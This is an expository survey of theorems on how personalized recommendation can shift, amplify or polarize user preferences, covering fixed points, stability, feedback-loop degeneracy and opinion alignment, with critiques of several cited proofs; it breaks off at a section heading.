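# Fixed points and stability of user preferences under personalized recommendation: what the theorems show

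## How a user and a recommender change each other, and what "stable" means

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a particular user will see from a large stock of videos, articles or products. It uses the user's past behavior to predict what they will click, watch or buy. Most work on these systems treats the user's taste as fixed and has the software discover it, but a smaller body of mathematical work allows taste to change. If people come to like what a platform shows them, the software is partly measuring the effects of its own past recommendations.

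The question is whether users' tastes in such a process settle, and where, or keep changing. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, describe the usual worry that recommendations tuned to short-term engagement can push users toward extreme positions, and that these users may in turn engage more. Theorems on the question conflict, largely because they assume different recommenders and different rules for how a person reacts to content.

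### The loop as two updates

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) describes the loop in a form that fits nearly all of the later models. At each step, the recommender serves one or more items based on its internal model of the user, and the user responds according to their current interests. The recommender then revises its model using the response, which is the update that the traditional literature studies. The user's interests may also shift, and the next step starts from the new model and the new interests.

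*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the user in terms from control engineering. The user's interests are an internal state, and behavior such as a purchase or the time spent on a page is the output. The recommender observes only the output, so its estimate of the interests can be wrong for a while, and the items it picks from a wrong estimate still change the user's interests.

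*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) gives a small but complete model with one user, one political issue and two kinds of article, for (+1) and against (−1). The recommender records only four counts: how often it has offered each kind and how often the user clicked on each. It mostly offers the kind that the user has clicked on in a larger share of offers. The headline alone moves the user's opinion, whether or not the user clicks. This is deliberate, because it means that the user absorbs both kinds of article alike and any bias in the opinion has to come from the recommendations. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the click matters: interest in an item moves one way after a click, and the same distance the other way when the user passes the item over.

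### A number or a direction

The preference state describes the user's taste at a given time and takes one of two mathematical forms. The simpler is a number. On a scale from −1 to 1, it records how far someone leans to either side of an issue, with 0 as neutral. Jiang and colleagues use one number per item and put no limit on its size.

The other form is a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per topic or attribute. Each item has a vector too. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the inner product, which measures how much the user likes the item and is called affinity in this setting. The idea comes from working software. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, models of this type became dominant in the era of the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting users' film ratings that opened in 2006. They typically have 20 to 100 numbers per user. Large current systems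 still compare user and item vectors in much the same way.

Several of the theorems also require every vector to have length one, so the squares of its entries add up to 1. Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, interpret this as a fixed "budget of importance" that each person spreads over the topics. For example, if a user at (0.6, 0.8) moves so that the first entry rises to 0.8, the second has to fall to 0.6. Hązła and colleagues concede that the size of an entry is ambiguous, since it could stand for strength of opinion, confidence or relative importance, and that they wanted a model they could solve. Their experiments with other measures of length gave similar behavior.

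How a model represents taste affects what a theorem can show. If a taste is a vector of fixed length, only its direction can change, so all possible tastes lie on a sphere. A user's taste therefore cannot grow without limit, as it can when it is an unbounded number.

### Three rules for how content changes taste

Under *biased assimilation*, people move toward content they already agree with and away from content they disagree with, a pattern that psychologists have reported in people given mixed evidence on a contested issue. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, write it for a preference vector p and an item vector q:

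p(t+1) = p(t) + η · (p(t)·q(t)) · q(t), rescaled to length one.

The term in brackets is the affinity, and η is the step size, which sets how far one item moves the user. The step size can stay constant, or shrink over time to represent a user who becomes less impressionable. Suppose η is 1 and the item is (1, 0). A user at (0.6, 0.8) has an affinity of 0.6 and moves to (1.2, 0.8), which rescales to about (0.83, 0.55), so the affinity rises to 0.83 in one step. A user at (−0.6, 0.8), who dislikes the item, ends at about (−0.83, 0.55) and dislikes it more. Oddly, an item and its exact opposite have the same effect, because the minus sign in the affinity cancels the one in the item.

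The rule also has versions in which a person's opinion is a single number. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012) includes a parameter for how strongly a person overweights the side they already favor. When this parameter is zero, the rule reduces to ordinary averaging.

*Averaging toward content* is the plainest rule. The new opinion x is a weighted mean of the old opinion and the position r of the item:

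x(t+1) = (1 − γ) · x(t) + γ · r(t).

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. In this model, a user who dislikes an item still moves toward it, whereas under biased assimilation the same user would move away from it.

*Averaging with an anchor* adds a pull back to the place where the user began:

x(t+1) = α · x(0) + β · x(t) + γ · r(t), with α + β + γ = 1.

Rossi and colleagues call x(0) the user's prejudice, meaning beliefs formed earlier from experience or from people the user trusts. When α is zero, the anchor disappears, leaving plain averaging. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also includes friends' opinions in the average.

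None of these rules describes boredom, in which repeated exposure to similar content can reduce a user's interest. Dean and Morgenstern note that this effect is the opposite of the one they study.

### Fixed points and stability

Given an item, or the recommender's rule for picking items, each update is a function f that maps the current preference state to the next one. A *fixed point* is a state x\* that f leaves unchanged, so f(x\*) = x\*. A user exactly at a fixed point stays there, but a user near it may move away. Under biased assimilation, for example, a user with zero affinity for an item does not change when it is shown, because the update adds zero times the item. If the user likes the item even slightly, showing it repeatedly makes the liking grow.

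So mathematicians also look at what happens near the point. A fixed point is *stable* if every user who starts close enough to it remains close. It is *attracting* if every user who starts close enough converges to it. The University of Minnesota Duluth's *Glossary and Definitions* describes a "sink" this way. IEEE's *Asymptotic stability* uses *asymptotically stable* only for points with both properties.

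Neither property implies the other in general. If content influenced nobody, every taste would be a stable fixed point, but none would attract. A fixed point can also attract without being stable. Suppose tastes are directions on a circle, and a rule turns every user clockwise until they reach north, where the turning slows to a stop. Everyone ends up at north, so north attracts. But a user nudged slightly clockwise of north travels almost the whole way round before returning, so north is not stable.

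When the state is a single number, the slope of the map at the fixed point x\* usually determines whether the point is stable. A smooth map is nearly a straight line close to x\*, so each update multiplies the user's displacement from x\* by roughly the slope. If the slope is strictly between −1 and 1, the displacement shrinks and the point is asymptotically stable. If the slope is below −1 or above 1, the displacement grows. A negative slope moves the user from one side of x\* to the other with each update. The University of Manchester's *Linearisation and equilibria* works through the straight-line case, x(n+1) = a·x(n) + b, where the fixed point is b/(1 − a) and the displacement after n steps is exactly aⁿ times the initial displacement. For a curved map, the result holds only near the fixed point, and a slope of exactly 1 or −1 doesn't determine whether the point is stable.

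The anchored rule gives a stable example with the values that Rossi and colleagues use in their simulations, α = 0.15, β = 0.70, γ = 0.15 and an initial opinion of 0.30. If the recommender shows only articles at +1, the update becomes x(t+1) = 0.7·x(t) + 0.195, which has a fixed point at 0.65 and a slope of 0.7. The opinion goes from 0.30 to 0.405, then 0.479, then 0.530, and reaches 0.640 after ten steps. If something raised the opinion to 0.9, the same update would bring it back down toward 0.65.

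Jiang and colleagues consider a straight-line rule for how interest in one item changes, which is unstable for some choices of numbers. Suppose the next interest is 1.1 times the present interest, minus 0.05. The fixed point is 0.5 and the slope is 1.1. A user who starts at exactly 0.5 stays there, but after fifty steps a user who starts at 0.51 reaches about 1.67, and one who starts at 0.49 falls to about −0.67.

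When preferences are vectors, the map has multipliers, called eigenvalues, along certain directions. These must all be smaller than 1 in size for a fixed point to be asymptotically stable. Users near a fixed point can move toward it along one direction and away from it along another. If recommendations are random, a user's preferences keep fluctuating and may never settle. In that case the theorems describe the average path, or what happens with high probability.

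### What the recommender is trying to do

A *myopic*, or greedy, recommender picks the item with the highest expected affinity or chance of a click now, and ignores how it will affect the user's later tastes. This is close to ordinary practice. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the basic strategy as ranking items by predicted score and showing the top ones, and they regard methods that plan over longer horizons as largely experimental.

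The usual measure is the *click-through rate*, the number of clicks divided by the number of recommendations. Rossi and colleagues set the chance of a click at ½ + ½·x·r, so a user with opinion 0.65 clicks on a +1 article 82.5% of the time and on a −1 article 17.5% of the time. This assumes that agreement makes people more likely to click. De Pasquale and colleagues make a similar assumption, but acknowledge that people also engage with things that enrage them.

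A recommender that always shows the current favorite may never learn that another item would do better. *Exploration* means sometimes showing an item other than the apparent best. Rossi and colleagues simulate a recommender that explores to learn which kind of article does better. In most of their simulations, it still shows the kind with the poorer record one time in twenty. In the model by De Pasquale and colleagues, the recommender already has access to the user's opinion, but it still mixes in random content to keep opinions away from the extremes.

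*Regret* is the most total reward a recommender could have earned over a period minus the total it did earn. If the best possible reward is 1 per step and the recommender averages 0.9 over a hundred steps, its regret is 10. If regret levels off, nearly all the losses came early, and if it grows in proportion to time, the losses never stop. Regret depends on how reward is defined. Dean and Morgenstern consider both the user's affinity for the recommended item and how close the user's current taste is to the original. A recommender can score very well on affinity while the original taste disappears.

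### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

De Pasquale and colleagues give an example in which several problems occur together. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and users update their opinions by averaging them with the content they see. The recommender shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. One group starts between 0.5 and 0.7, and another between 0.3 and 0.5. The upper group drifts to 1 and the lower group to 0, so two people who began at 0.51 and 0.49 finish at opposite ends of the scale. Every user becomes extreme, the population splits, the initial differences within each group vanish, and each user sees only one kind of content. These effects can also occur separately.

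*Extremity* is how far one user's opinion lies from the middle. If the whole population had started above 0.5, everyone would have finished at 1, extreme and in complete agreement. The literature does not always distinguish extremity from polarization. Mariano and Frasca use the name polarization for a penalty equal to a weighted sum of squared opinions, with neutrality at zero, so the penalty is large even when a crowd unanimously holds one extreme view.

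*Polarization* of a population concerns differences between people. Dandekar and colleagues add up the squared differences in opinion between connected people, weighting each by the strength of their tie, and call a process polarizing if the total rises. The unanimous crowd would score zero. For preference vectors, Hązła and colleagues use a much stricter condition, in which any two people's vectors end up either the same or exactly opposite, so that the two agree on everything or disagree on everything. Strong views on every issue aren't enough to meet this condition, because if people held them in all possible combinations, two people picked at random would still agree on about half the issues.

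Dean and Morgenstern use *mode collapse* to mean a local loss of variety, in which users who start near the same item all converge to it. With many items on offer, this can produce many small clusters in different directions rather than two opposed groups. Schüepp and colleagues measure clustering with a score that compares each user's distance from their own cluster with their distance from the nearest other cluster. Tight clusters score high regardless of how many there are.

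*Narrow exposure* can occur without any change in taste. Jiang and colleagues use "filter bubble" only for a recommender serving a limited range of content, and "echo chamber" for the reinforcement of a user's interest by repeated exposure. A person with fixed tastes who gets the same five items every day is in a filter bubble, but their preferences have not drifted. A platform can therefore detect narrowing from its records of what it served without learning whether anyone's preferences changed. Preferences can also drift without narrow exposure. Jiang and colleagues find that if interests reinforce themselves strongly enough, they will slowly move to extremes even when the recommender picks items uniformly at random.

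## The view that reinforced interests have no stable resting point

If interests can drift to extremes even under random recommendations, the cause must lie partly in how people respond to content. Several theorems model this response by assuming that likes and dislikes reinforce themselves. Under that assumption, a moderate taste can be a fixed point but not an attracting one.

### One person in a fixed environment

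Dandekar and colleagues prove the simplest such result. One person holds an opinion x between 0 and 1, which is their degree of support for one side of an issue. The person hears from news media, the internet and the organizations they belong to, and the average opinion of these sources, s, never changes. The next opinion is

x(t+1) = [w·x + s·xᵇ] / [w + s·xᵇ + (1 − s)·(1 − x)ᵇ],

where x on the right is the present opinion and w is the weight the person gives it. The person multiplies the support they hear for side 1 by xᵇ, and the support they hear for side 0 by (1 − x)ᵇ, where b is the bias parameter. At b = 2, someone with an opinion of 0.8 has multipliers of 0.64 and 0.04, so they count evidence for their own side sixteen times as heavily as evidence against it.

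The rule is easier to follow in odds, x/(1 − x). If w is zero, the new odds are the old odds raised to the power b, times s/(1 − s). For any b other than 1, exactly one opinion strictly between 0 and 1 stays put under this rule. Dandekar and colleagues call it the polarization threshold, x̂, and its odds are

x̂/(1 − x̂) = (s/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − b)).

Each step multiplies the gap between the person's log-odds and the threshold's log-odds by exactly b, so b is the slope of the map on the log-odds scale. If b is below 1, the gap shrinks and everyone converges to the threshold. If b is above 1, the gap grows and the threshold is unstable. A positive w slows the movement without changing the threshold.

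Suppose b is 2 and s is 0.6, so the environment leans mildly toward side 1 and the threshold is 0.4. With w = 0, a person who starts at 0.45 moves to 0.50, 0.60, 0.77, 0.95 and then 0.998. A person who starts at 0.35 moves to 0.30, 0.22, 0.11, 0.02 and then below 0.001. Both hear the same thing, but the first person, who was slightly opposed to side 1, ends up fully in favor, and the second ends up totally opposed even though most of what they hear supports side 1. With w = 1, the first step from 0.45 reaches only 0.46. If b were 0.5 instead, both people would settle at about 0.69, somewhat more extreme than their sources.

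For general w and b above 1, an opinion that starts above the threshold rises at every step but can't pass 1, so it must converge. The update is continuous, so the limit must be a fixed point. No fixed point lies strictly between the threshold and 1, so the limit is 1. By the same argument, opinions that start below the threshold converge to 0.

When b = 1, the log-odds shift by the same amount at every step, so the person moves all the way to whichever side the environment favors, however slightly, and stays put if the environment is balanced. The 2012 preprint by Dandekar and colleagues gave s as the limit of the threshold as b approaches 1. The published version corrects this limit to 1, ½ or 0, depending on whether s is above, at or below ½.

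This theorem does not include a recommender, although Dandekar and colleagues separately compare several recommendation algorithms. The instability applies only to moderate opinions. When b exceeds 1, the two extremes are asymptotically stable fixed points, where people do come to rest. For example, a person at 0.99 who is nudged to 0.98 returns toward 1.

### Interest in an item that keeps coming back

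Jiang and colleagues place no upper or lower limit on a user's interest in an item, μ. Each time the user sees the item, μ changes by a random amount that may depend on its current value. They measure how far the user's interests have moved from their starting values by taking the square root of the summed squared changes across items.

They define interests as *weakly degenerate* if, with probability 1, the distance exceeds every limit at some point. Interests are *strongly degenerate* if, with probability 1, the distance tends to infinity, meaning that it eventually stays above any given limit. A gambler who bets a dollar on each toss of a fair coin, with unlimited credit, has winnings that are weakly but not strongly degenerate. The winnings will exceed a million dollars at some point, but they will also keep returning to zero.

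Theorem 1 gives conditions for weak degeneracy. There must be a level of interest at or above which interest always has some chance of rising, and at or below which it always has some chance of falling. A technical condition also requires the distribution of steps to vary continuously around zero. The proof shows why the chances of rising and falling can be of any size. For any bounded range of interest, continuity guarantees a positive number ε such that interest in the upper part of the range rises by at least ε with probability at least ε, and similarly for falls in the lower part. A long enough run of steps in one direction carries interest out of the range. The probability of such a run is always at least some fixed positive number, so with unlimited attempts interest eventually leaves the range.

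Theorem 2 proves strong degeneracy under two additional conditions. The steps must be bounded in size, and the expected step must be above some positive constant when interest is high enough and below the negative of that constant when interest is low enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity, because this outward pull adds up over time while the random part of the steps averages out to zero.

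In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues also cover the opposite case. If each update brings any two levels of interest closer together, every user converges to the same resting point.

Random recommendations can't prevent degeneracy because both theorems depend only on the steps at which the user sees the item. Items are independent in this model, so the user's interest in an item changes only at those steps. A recommender that picks 5 of 100 items at random shows each item about once every 20 steps, and infinitely often over unlimited time. Random selection therefore makes the process twenty times slower than showing the item at every step, but doesn't stop it.

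As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues propose showing each item only a limited number of times, which requires new items. A recommender that serves five items per step makes 5t showings in t steps. If the pool grows more slowly than in proportion to t, the average number of showings per item rises without limit, so some items must exceed any cap. Their conclusion that at least one item then appears infinitely often is slightly too strong. A platform could show one item for a day, the next for two days, the next for three, and so on, retiring each one afterward. Every item would then have a finite run, although the pool would grow only with the square root of time. Linear growth is still required, however, because they measure degeneracy in an infinite pool by the largest change in interest in any item, and the lengthening runs move interest in later items further and further.

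Linear growth of the pool is still not enough. Suppose the pool starts with 100 items and gains five per step, while the recommender picks five at random each step. An original item appears about six times on average in the first 10,000 steps and ever more rarely after that, but its expected number of appearances keeps growing with the logarithm of time, without bound. The user is protected by a cap on how many times each item is shown, which a growing pool makes possible but does not guarantee.

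### The simulation, and the items that do not diverge

Jiang and colleagues also simulate a user who is shown five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and average the results over 30 runs. The user's initial interest in each item lies between −1 and 1. The chance of a click on an item is φ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's current interest in it, so an interest of zero gives a 50% chance. Interest rises by δ after a click and falls by δ after a pass, and δ differs between items.

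Interests degenerated fastest by far under the Optimal Oracle, which always shows the five items with the largest δ, even if the user dislikes them, and so pushes some interests far below zero. The Oracle was second. It has access to the user's current interests and shows the five items with the highest. Two standard learning methods followed. Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each item at random and shows the items with the highest draws. Upper confidence bound (UCB) shows every unseen item first and gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown. Interests degenerated slowest under random selection. Under every other method, both the items served and the user's top interests soon narrowed to about five.

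Making the Oracle's scores slightly less accurate by adding noise sped up degeneration, because the noiseless version could keep recommending whatever the user happened to like at the start and miss items with a larger δ. Adding more noise then slowed degeneration down. In runs of 10,000 steps with growing pools, random selection and UCB appeared to stop degenerating when the pool grew only with the square root of time. Thompson sampling needed linear growth, and both oracles degenerated at every growth rate tried. For random selection, the apparent halt can't be permanent, because an original item would have appeared about 130 times by the end of such a run and that count keeps rising without limit.

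Jiang and colleagues state that, by Theorem 2, interest in every simulated item goes to plus or minus infinity. This is wrong for about half of the items. They draw δ uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01, so it is negative about half the time. For those items a click lowers interest and a pass raises it. The expected step is

δ·φ(μ) − δ·(1 − φ(μ)) = δ·(2φ(μ) − 1).

With δ = −0.01, an item with an interest of 1 has a click probability of 0.73 and an expected step of −0.0046. At an interest of −1, the expected step is +0.0046. Interest in these items moves toward zero on average from both sides, as when a person tires of something and then misses it, whereas Theorem 2 requires interest to move away from zero.

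Items with a positive δ satisfy Theorem 2, though chance can determine whether the user comes to like or dislike them. If δ is 0.01 and interest starts at 0.1, there is about a one in six chance that the user's dislike of the item will grow without limit. If interest starts at 0.5, that chance is less than one in a million.

The error does not change the measured ranking of the five algorithms, because the simulation used whatever values of δ it drew. It does affect Jiang and colleagues' formulas for long-run speed, which assume that every item diverges. For random selection, removing the items with negative δ lowers the predicted speed by about 30%.

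Theorem 1 still applies to items with negative δ, because a click and a pass are both possible at any level of interest, so interest can always move either way. Interest in these items is therefore weakly degenerate. But the long-run distribution of interest in an item with δ = −0.01 is close to a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Interest in such an item needs on the order of 10²³ showings to climb from neutral to 1, which at one showing per second is hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe.

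So an interest can be weakly degenerate and still, for any practical purpose, settle down. Even an ordinary stable system is weakly degenerate if it has the right kind of noise. Suppose each update moves a user 30% of the way back to a fixed resting point and then adds a normally distributed disturbance. The user keeps returning toward the resting point, but a normal distribution has no largest value, so the disturbances eventually exceed any limit and the user counts as weakly degenerate under Theorem 1. Only Theorem 2 describes interests that leave and stay away, and it relies on an outward pull, which is a substantive assumption about people.

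### A recommender that learns as the user drifts

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues object that the model of Jiang and colleagues leaves out how recommenders work. That model has no systematic rule for choosing items, and a user's reaction to one video provides no information about similar videos. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues instead study matrix factorization, which fits user and item vectors to a large table of ratings.

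The system has a vector u for the user and an unchanging vector x for each item. Their inner product is the item's score s, and the system predicts a like with probability φ(s), the same S-shaped curve as before. It chooses what to show by *softmax*, a random choice in which an item's probability is proportional to e^(βs). When β is near zero all items are about equally likely, and as β grows the choice approaches always showing the top item. The system then adjusts u by gradient descent, a standard method that shifts u so as to make the observed response more probable. On average, the adjustment is

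u(t+1) = u(t) + η · Σ P(x) · [true probability − predicted probability] · x,

where the sum runs over all items, P(x) is the chance of showing item x, and η is the learning rate.

The model represents the user's drift with the function r(s) = K·s·e^(−s²), where K is about 2.33 to keep r between −1 and 1. The true probability of a like is φ(s) + γ·α·r(s). The user's sensitivity, γ, is between 0 and 1, and α keeps the result a valid probability by equaling 1 − φ(s) for positive scores and φ(s) for negative ones. With γ at 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% probability of a like, while the true probability is 79%. At a score of −0.5, the predicted probability is 38% and the true one is 21%. The gap is small when opinions are strong, at about half a percentage point for a score of 2.

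Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the item vectors span the whole space, the system's only fixed point is u = 0, a user who is indifferent to everything. Under the same condition, they prove that u gets longer at every step from any other starting point.

The paper's proof uses eigenvalues, but there is a shorter one. The user likes an item x more often than predicted if its score u·x is positive and less often if it is negative, so u moves toward x in the first case and away from it in the second. In both cases the change is a positive multiple of (u·x)·x, which is the biased-assimilation update without the rescaling. The squared length of u therefore grows by at least a sum of positive multiples of (u·x)². That sum is zero only if every score is zero, and with items in every dimension this happens only at u = 0.

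A fixed point exists, but users who start near it do not converge to it. Facebook's summary of the research, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), wrongly states that no fixed point exists.

#### Why the system never catches up

This result depends heavily on how Kalimeris and colleagues define the user's true taste. They define it only in terms of the system's score, and it always lies a little further from neutral than the system's prediction. When the system corrects its estimate, the true taste also moves further from neutral, so the prediction error that drives the growth never disappears.

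The definition also rules out an ordinary mistake, such as the system giving a horror film a positive score for someone who can't stand horror. In this model, a positive score means by definition that the user likes the film even more than predicted. The drift also doesn't depend on what the user has seen, because the equation applies to every item at every moment, including items that the recommender has never shown. Kalimeris and colleagues describe sensitivity in words as a bound on the gap between truth and prediction, but their definition fixes the gap exactly. With only a bound, the gap could be zero and any u could be a fixed point.

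The result depends on whether the user has a separate preference state. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024) model users with such a state, which moves toward the recommendations. They find that under certain conditions the system learns users' preferences, even though it wrongly treats them as fixed.

#### Growing is weaker than diverging

Kalimeris and colleagues say that their results hold for any sequence of learning rates. The growth result does, but a quantity can keep growing and stay bounded, as in 0.9, 0.99, 0.999. Each update moves u by at most η times γ times the length of the longest item vector. If the learning rate at step t is 1/t², the rates add up to about 1.64, so the total movement is finite and u converges. The origin is then stable, though not attracting.

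With a constant learning rate, the length of u grows without limit. Within any bounded range of lengths away from zero, each step adds at least a fixed amount, so the length must eventually leave the range. The growth can become very slow, however, because the drift function falls off steeply at high scores.

Kalimeris and colleagues suggest slower learning as a way to limit amplification, and it helped in their simulations. However, two of the schedules they tried, which shrink roughly as 1/t and 1/√t, don't shrink fast enough to keep u bounded forever. The remedy also calls for caution because the model ties the user's taste to the system's estimate, so slowing the estimate automatically slows changes in taste. Real people's tastes would not stop changing just because a platform stopped updating its records.

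In a third result, Kalimeris and colleagues state that if the item features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, every nonzero item score keeps its sign and moves further from zero. The proof treats two different matrix products as the identity, which is valid only when there are exactly as many items as dimensions. Real platforms have far more items, and the claim can fail in that case. For example, suppose three item vectors of equal length lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a user strongly likes the first item and mildly likes the second. If the softmax strongly favors the first, the user moves toward it, and the score of the second falls instead of rising.

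#### The simulations

The simulations support a looser version of the claim. Kalimeris and colleagues used 15-dimensional vectors for users and items. Some runs had 100,000 artificial items, and others took their starting vectors from real ratings of 10,208 films and 982 songs. In every run the user's vector grew. The average probability of a like rose toward 1 for items with positive scores and fell toward 0 for the rest, and recommendations concentrated on items resembling the user's initial vector. More sensitive users changed faster.

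They also divided an artificial catalog into regular and problematic items and gave the user an initial leaning toward the problematic ones. Even when problematic items made up only 0.1% of the catalog, the system kept becoming more likely to recommend one. Regular items that resembled the problematic ones led the system toward them.

The film and song data only make the starting points realistic. The model generated every later reaction using the drift function, so these runs show what follows from the assumption about users but can't test it.

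### The Facebook experiment

Kalimeris and colleagues also report an experiment on a large video recommender at Facebook, involving videos with borderline nudity that the platform's rules allowed but some users flagged as a problem. A classifier identified people for whom such videos had averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For those in the treatment group, the platform multiplied the scores of these videos by 0.1. The experiment lasted three weeks, with about 37,000 users in each group. The treatment group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and its overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

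The experiment is useful evidence about a ranking change, but it doesn't test the theorem, which concerns how a person's tastes change when nobody intervenes. The experiment measured what people saw and how much they interacted, not their tastes. Cutting a video's score by 90% will reduce how often it appears even if nobody's preferences change. The gap between the groups could have widened because users' tastes changed, or because the system received fewer clicks on such videos and lowered its estimates.

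The rise in interactions is no better evidence of drift. In the model, users like high-scoring items even more than the system predicts, so there is no obvious reason for demoting those items to increase engagement. A simpler explanation is that the system had been overestimating how much of this content people wanted, which could happen even if their tastes never changed. To look for drift, the platform could have ended the intervention, shown both groups the same random selection of videos, and compared their reactions.

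Two of the Facebook researchers later worked on a model with a different result. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) keep the attraction toward whatever the user consumes but add a second attraction, toward the user's "inherent profile". They prove that if the item vectors are short enough, then for any given recommendation policy, exactly one profile stays unchanged.

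## The view that identical content is enough to split a population in two

Jiang et al. and Kalimeris et al. study one user at a time. When tastes reinforce themselves, differences between users can also grow, even if everyone sees the same content. Hązła et al. prove this in a model with no recommender and no contact between users. A sequence of *interventions*, such as advertisements or news stories, reaches the whole population. Opinions and interventions are unit vectors with one entry per topic.

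### One message, two reactions

Users react to an intervention v by biased assimilation, which adds η · (u·v) · v to each opinion u and rescales the result to length one.

With two topics, every opinion is a direction in the plane. Suppose η is 1, the intervention points at 0°, and two users start at 60° and 120°. Their affinities for the intervention are 0.5 and −0.5, so the first user moves to about 41° and the second to about 139°. Showing both users the same intervention once widens the angle between them from 60° to 98°. After five showings, they are at about 3° and 177°.

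Other messages bring the same two users together. For example, both like an intervention at 90°, which would move them to 74° and 106° and narrow the angle between them from 60° to 32°.

Hązła and colleagues also study interventions that each point in a uniformly random direction. For any step size and number of topics, the expected angle between two users after the next intervention equals the angle between them now. Yet with two or more topics, the angle converges with probability 1 to either 0° or 180°, so any two users end up agreeing on everything or disagreeing on everything.

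The angle between the two opinions must converge because it is a bounded martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. It can't converge to an angle strictly between 0° and 180°, because at any such angle the next intervention has some fixed chance of changing it by at least some fixed amount. With more than two topics, only the part of the intervention that lies in the plane of the two opinions affects the angle, and that part acts like a weaker intervention in two dimensions.

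Because the average angle between two users stays constant and each pair must finish at 0° or 180°, users who start 60° apart have a one in three chance of ending up opposed. For users who start 90° apart, the chance is one half.

Opinions that start exactly opposite stay exactly opposite. So if users' starting opinions are drawn independently from a distribution in which every opinion is as likely as its opposite, each user is equally likely to join either camp. Among 1,000 such users, each camp would have about 469 to 531 members 95% of the time. A population that starts close together will probably stay together, which also counts as polarization under the theorem.

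Each new intervention moves both camps while keeping them opposite, so the relation between users settles but no single user's opinion converges.

All this depends on the assumption that people move away from messages they dislike. Hązła and colleagues cite an experiment in which exposure to opposing views made social media users more extreme, but acknowledge research in which it reduced polarization.

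### Why everyone lines up

Another way to see the result is that the update is linear before the rescaling. It multiplies u by a matrix that stretches the component along v by a factor of 1 + η and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. Rescaling changes only a vector's length, so doing it once at the end gives the same result. After t interventions, every user's opinion is their starting vector multiplied by the same t matrices and then rescaled.

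A long product of random matrices usually stretches one direction far more than the others. Suppose the product stretches vectors by 1,000 along the east-west axis and by 10 along the north-south axis. A user at (0.6, 0.8) goes to (600, 8), which is less than one degree from due east. A user at (−0.6, 0.8) ends up equally close to due west. Only users who started very near due north or south do not end up close to east or west, and further stretching moves most of them there too.

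*Lyapunov exponents and eigenvalues of products of random matrices* (Reddy, 2016) collects standard theorems on when this happens. The matrices must be *contracting*, meaning that some products of them, once rescaled, come arbitrarily close to a matrix that sends everything onto a single line. They must also be *strongly irreducible*, meaning that no finite collection of lines, planes or larger subspaces, short of the whole space, is mapped onto itself by all of them. If these conditions hold and very large stretches and compressions are rare enough, any two vectors line up exponentially fast, up to sign.

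Uniformly random interventions meet these conditions. Repeating one intervention many times moves nearly every vector toward the line that intervention spans, and interventions from every direction leave no finite collection of subspaces unchanged.

With two topics, the speed has a simple formula. Over a long run, each intervention multiplies a small angle between two users by a typical factor of

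(1 + η) / (1 + η/2)².

For η = 1 this is 8/9, so a small disagreement halves about every six interventions. For η = 0.1, halving takes about 300 interventions. The factor is a geometric mean, whereas the ordinary average is exactly 1. A few large increases balance many small decreases, so the expected angle can stay constant while nearly every small angle shrinks.

The argument requires everyone to receive the same sequence of content. If a recommender picks a different item for each user, it multiplies their opinions by different matrices, which need not favor the same direction.

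Crane and Volkov (2024), in *Gaussian consensus processes and their Lyapunov exponents*, reach a related result without assuming that people react against anything. In their model, each person mixes their old opinion with a random draw centered on the population's average, and the spread of that draw is proportional to the current spread of opinions. Also using products of random matrices, they prove that people's opinions on any two topics become perfectly correlated, positively or negatively. A one-dimensional "political spectrum" emerges, and chance determines its direction. This happens even when all opinions are converging to a single point, because the shrinking differences between people still line up.

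People in this model spread out along the line instead of gathering at two points. In the model of Hązła and colleagues, the shared matrices pull everyone toward one line through the origin, and rescaling opinions to a fixed length leaves only two possible points on it. Without the rescaling, users would still line up, but some would hold the common set of views much more strongly than others. The theorem is therefore better evidence that opinions on separate topics become linked than that everyone's views become equally strong.

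In Crane and Volkov's model, alignment slows roughly in proportion to the size of the population, but the rate for broadcast interventions does not depend on the number of users, because the matrices act on topics rather than people.

### Two influencers, and one with a plan

Random directions are an extreme case. Hązła and colleagues also consider two competing influencers with fixed messages, v and v′. At each step, a coin toss decides whose message goes out. If the angle between the messages is less than 90°, nearly every opinion converges either to the region between v and v′ or to the region between their opposites. The exceptions are users with no affinity for either message, whose opinions never move. If the angle is more than 90°, the same result holds with one message replaced by its opposite, because a message and its opposite have the same effect.

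Users in the same region could still disagree. Hązła and colleagues prove that these users end up in full agreement if the inner product of the messages is greater than 1/√(2 + η), which for η = 1 means the messages are less than about 55° apart. Their simulations suggested that any angle other than 90° would be enough, but they did not prove this.

The matrix theorem proves it. If repeatedly showing v maps a finite set of lines in the plane of the two messages onto itself, that set can contain only the line through v and the line perpendicular to it. The same holds for v′ and its two lines. The two pairs share no line unless the messages are parallel or perpendicular, so at any other angle the matrices are strongly irreducible in that plane. They are also contracting, as before. The parts of users' opinions that lie in the plane therefore line up, and the parts outside it become negligible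 as the stretching continues.

#### Choosing messages for a purpose

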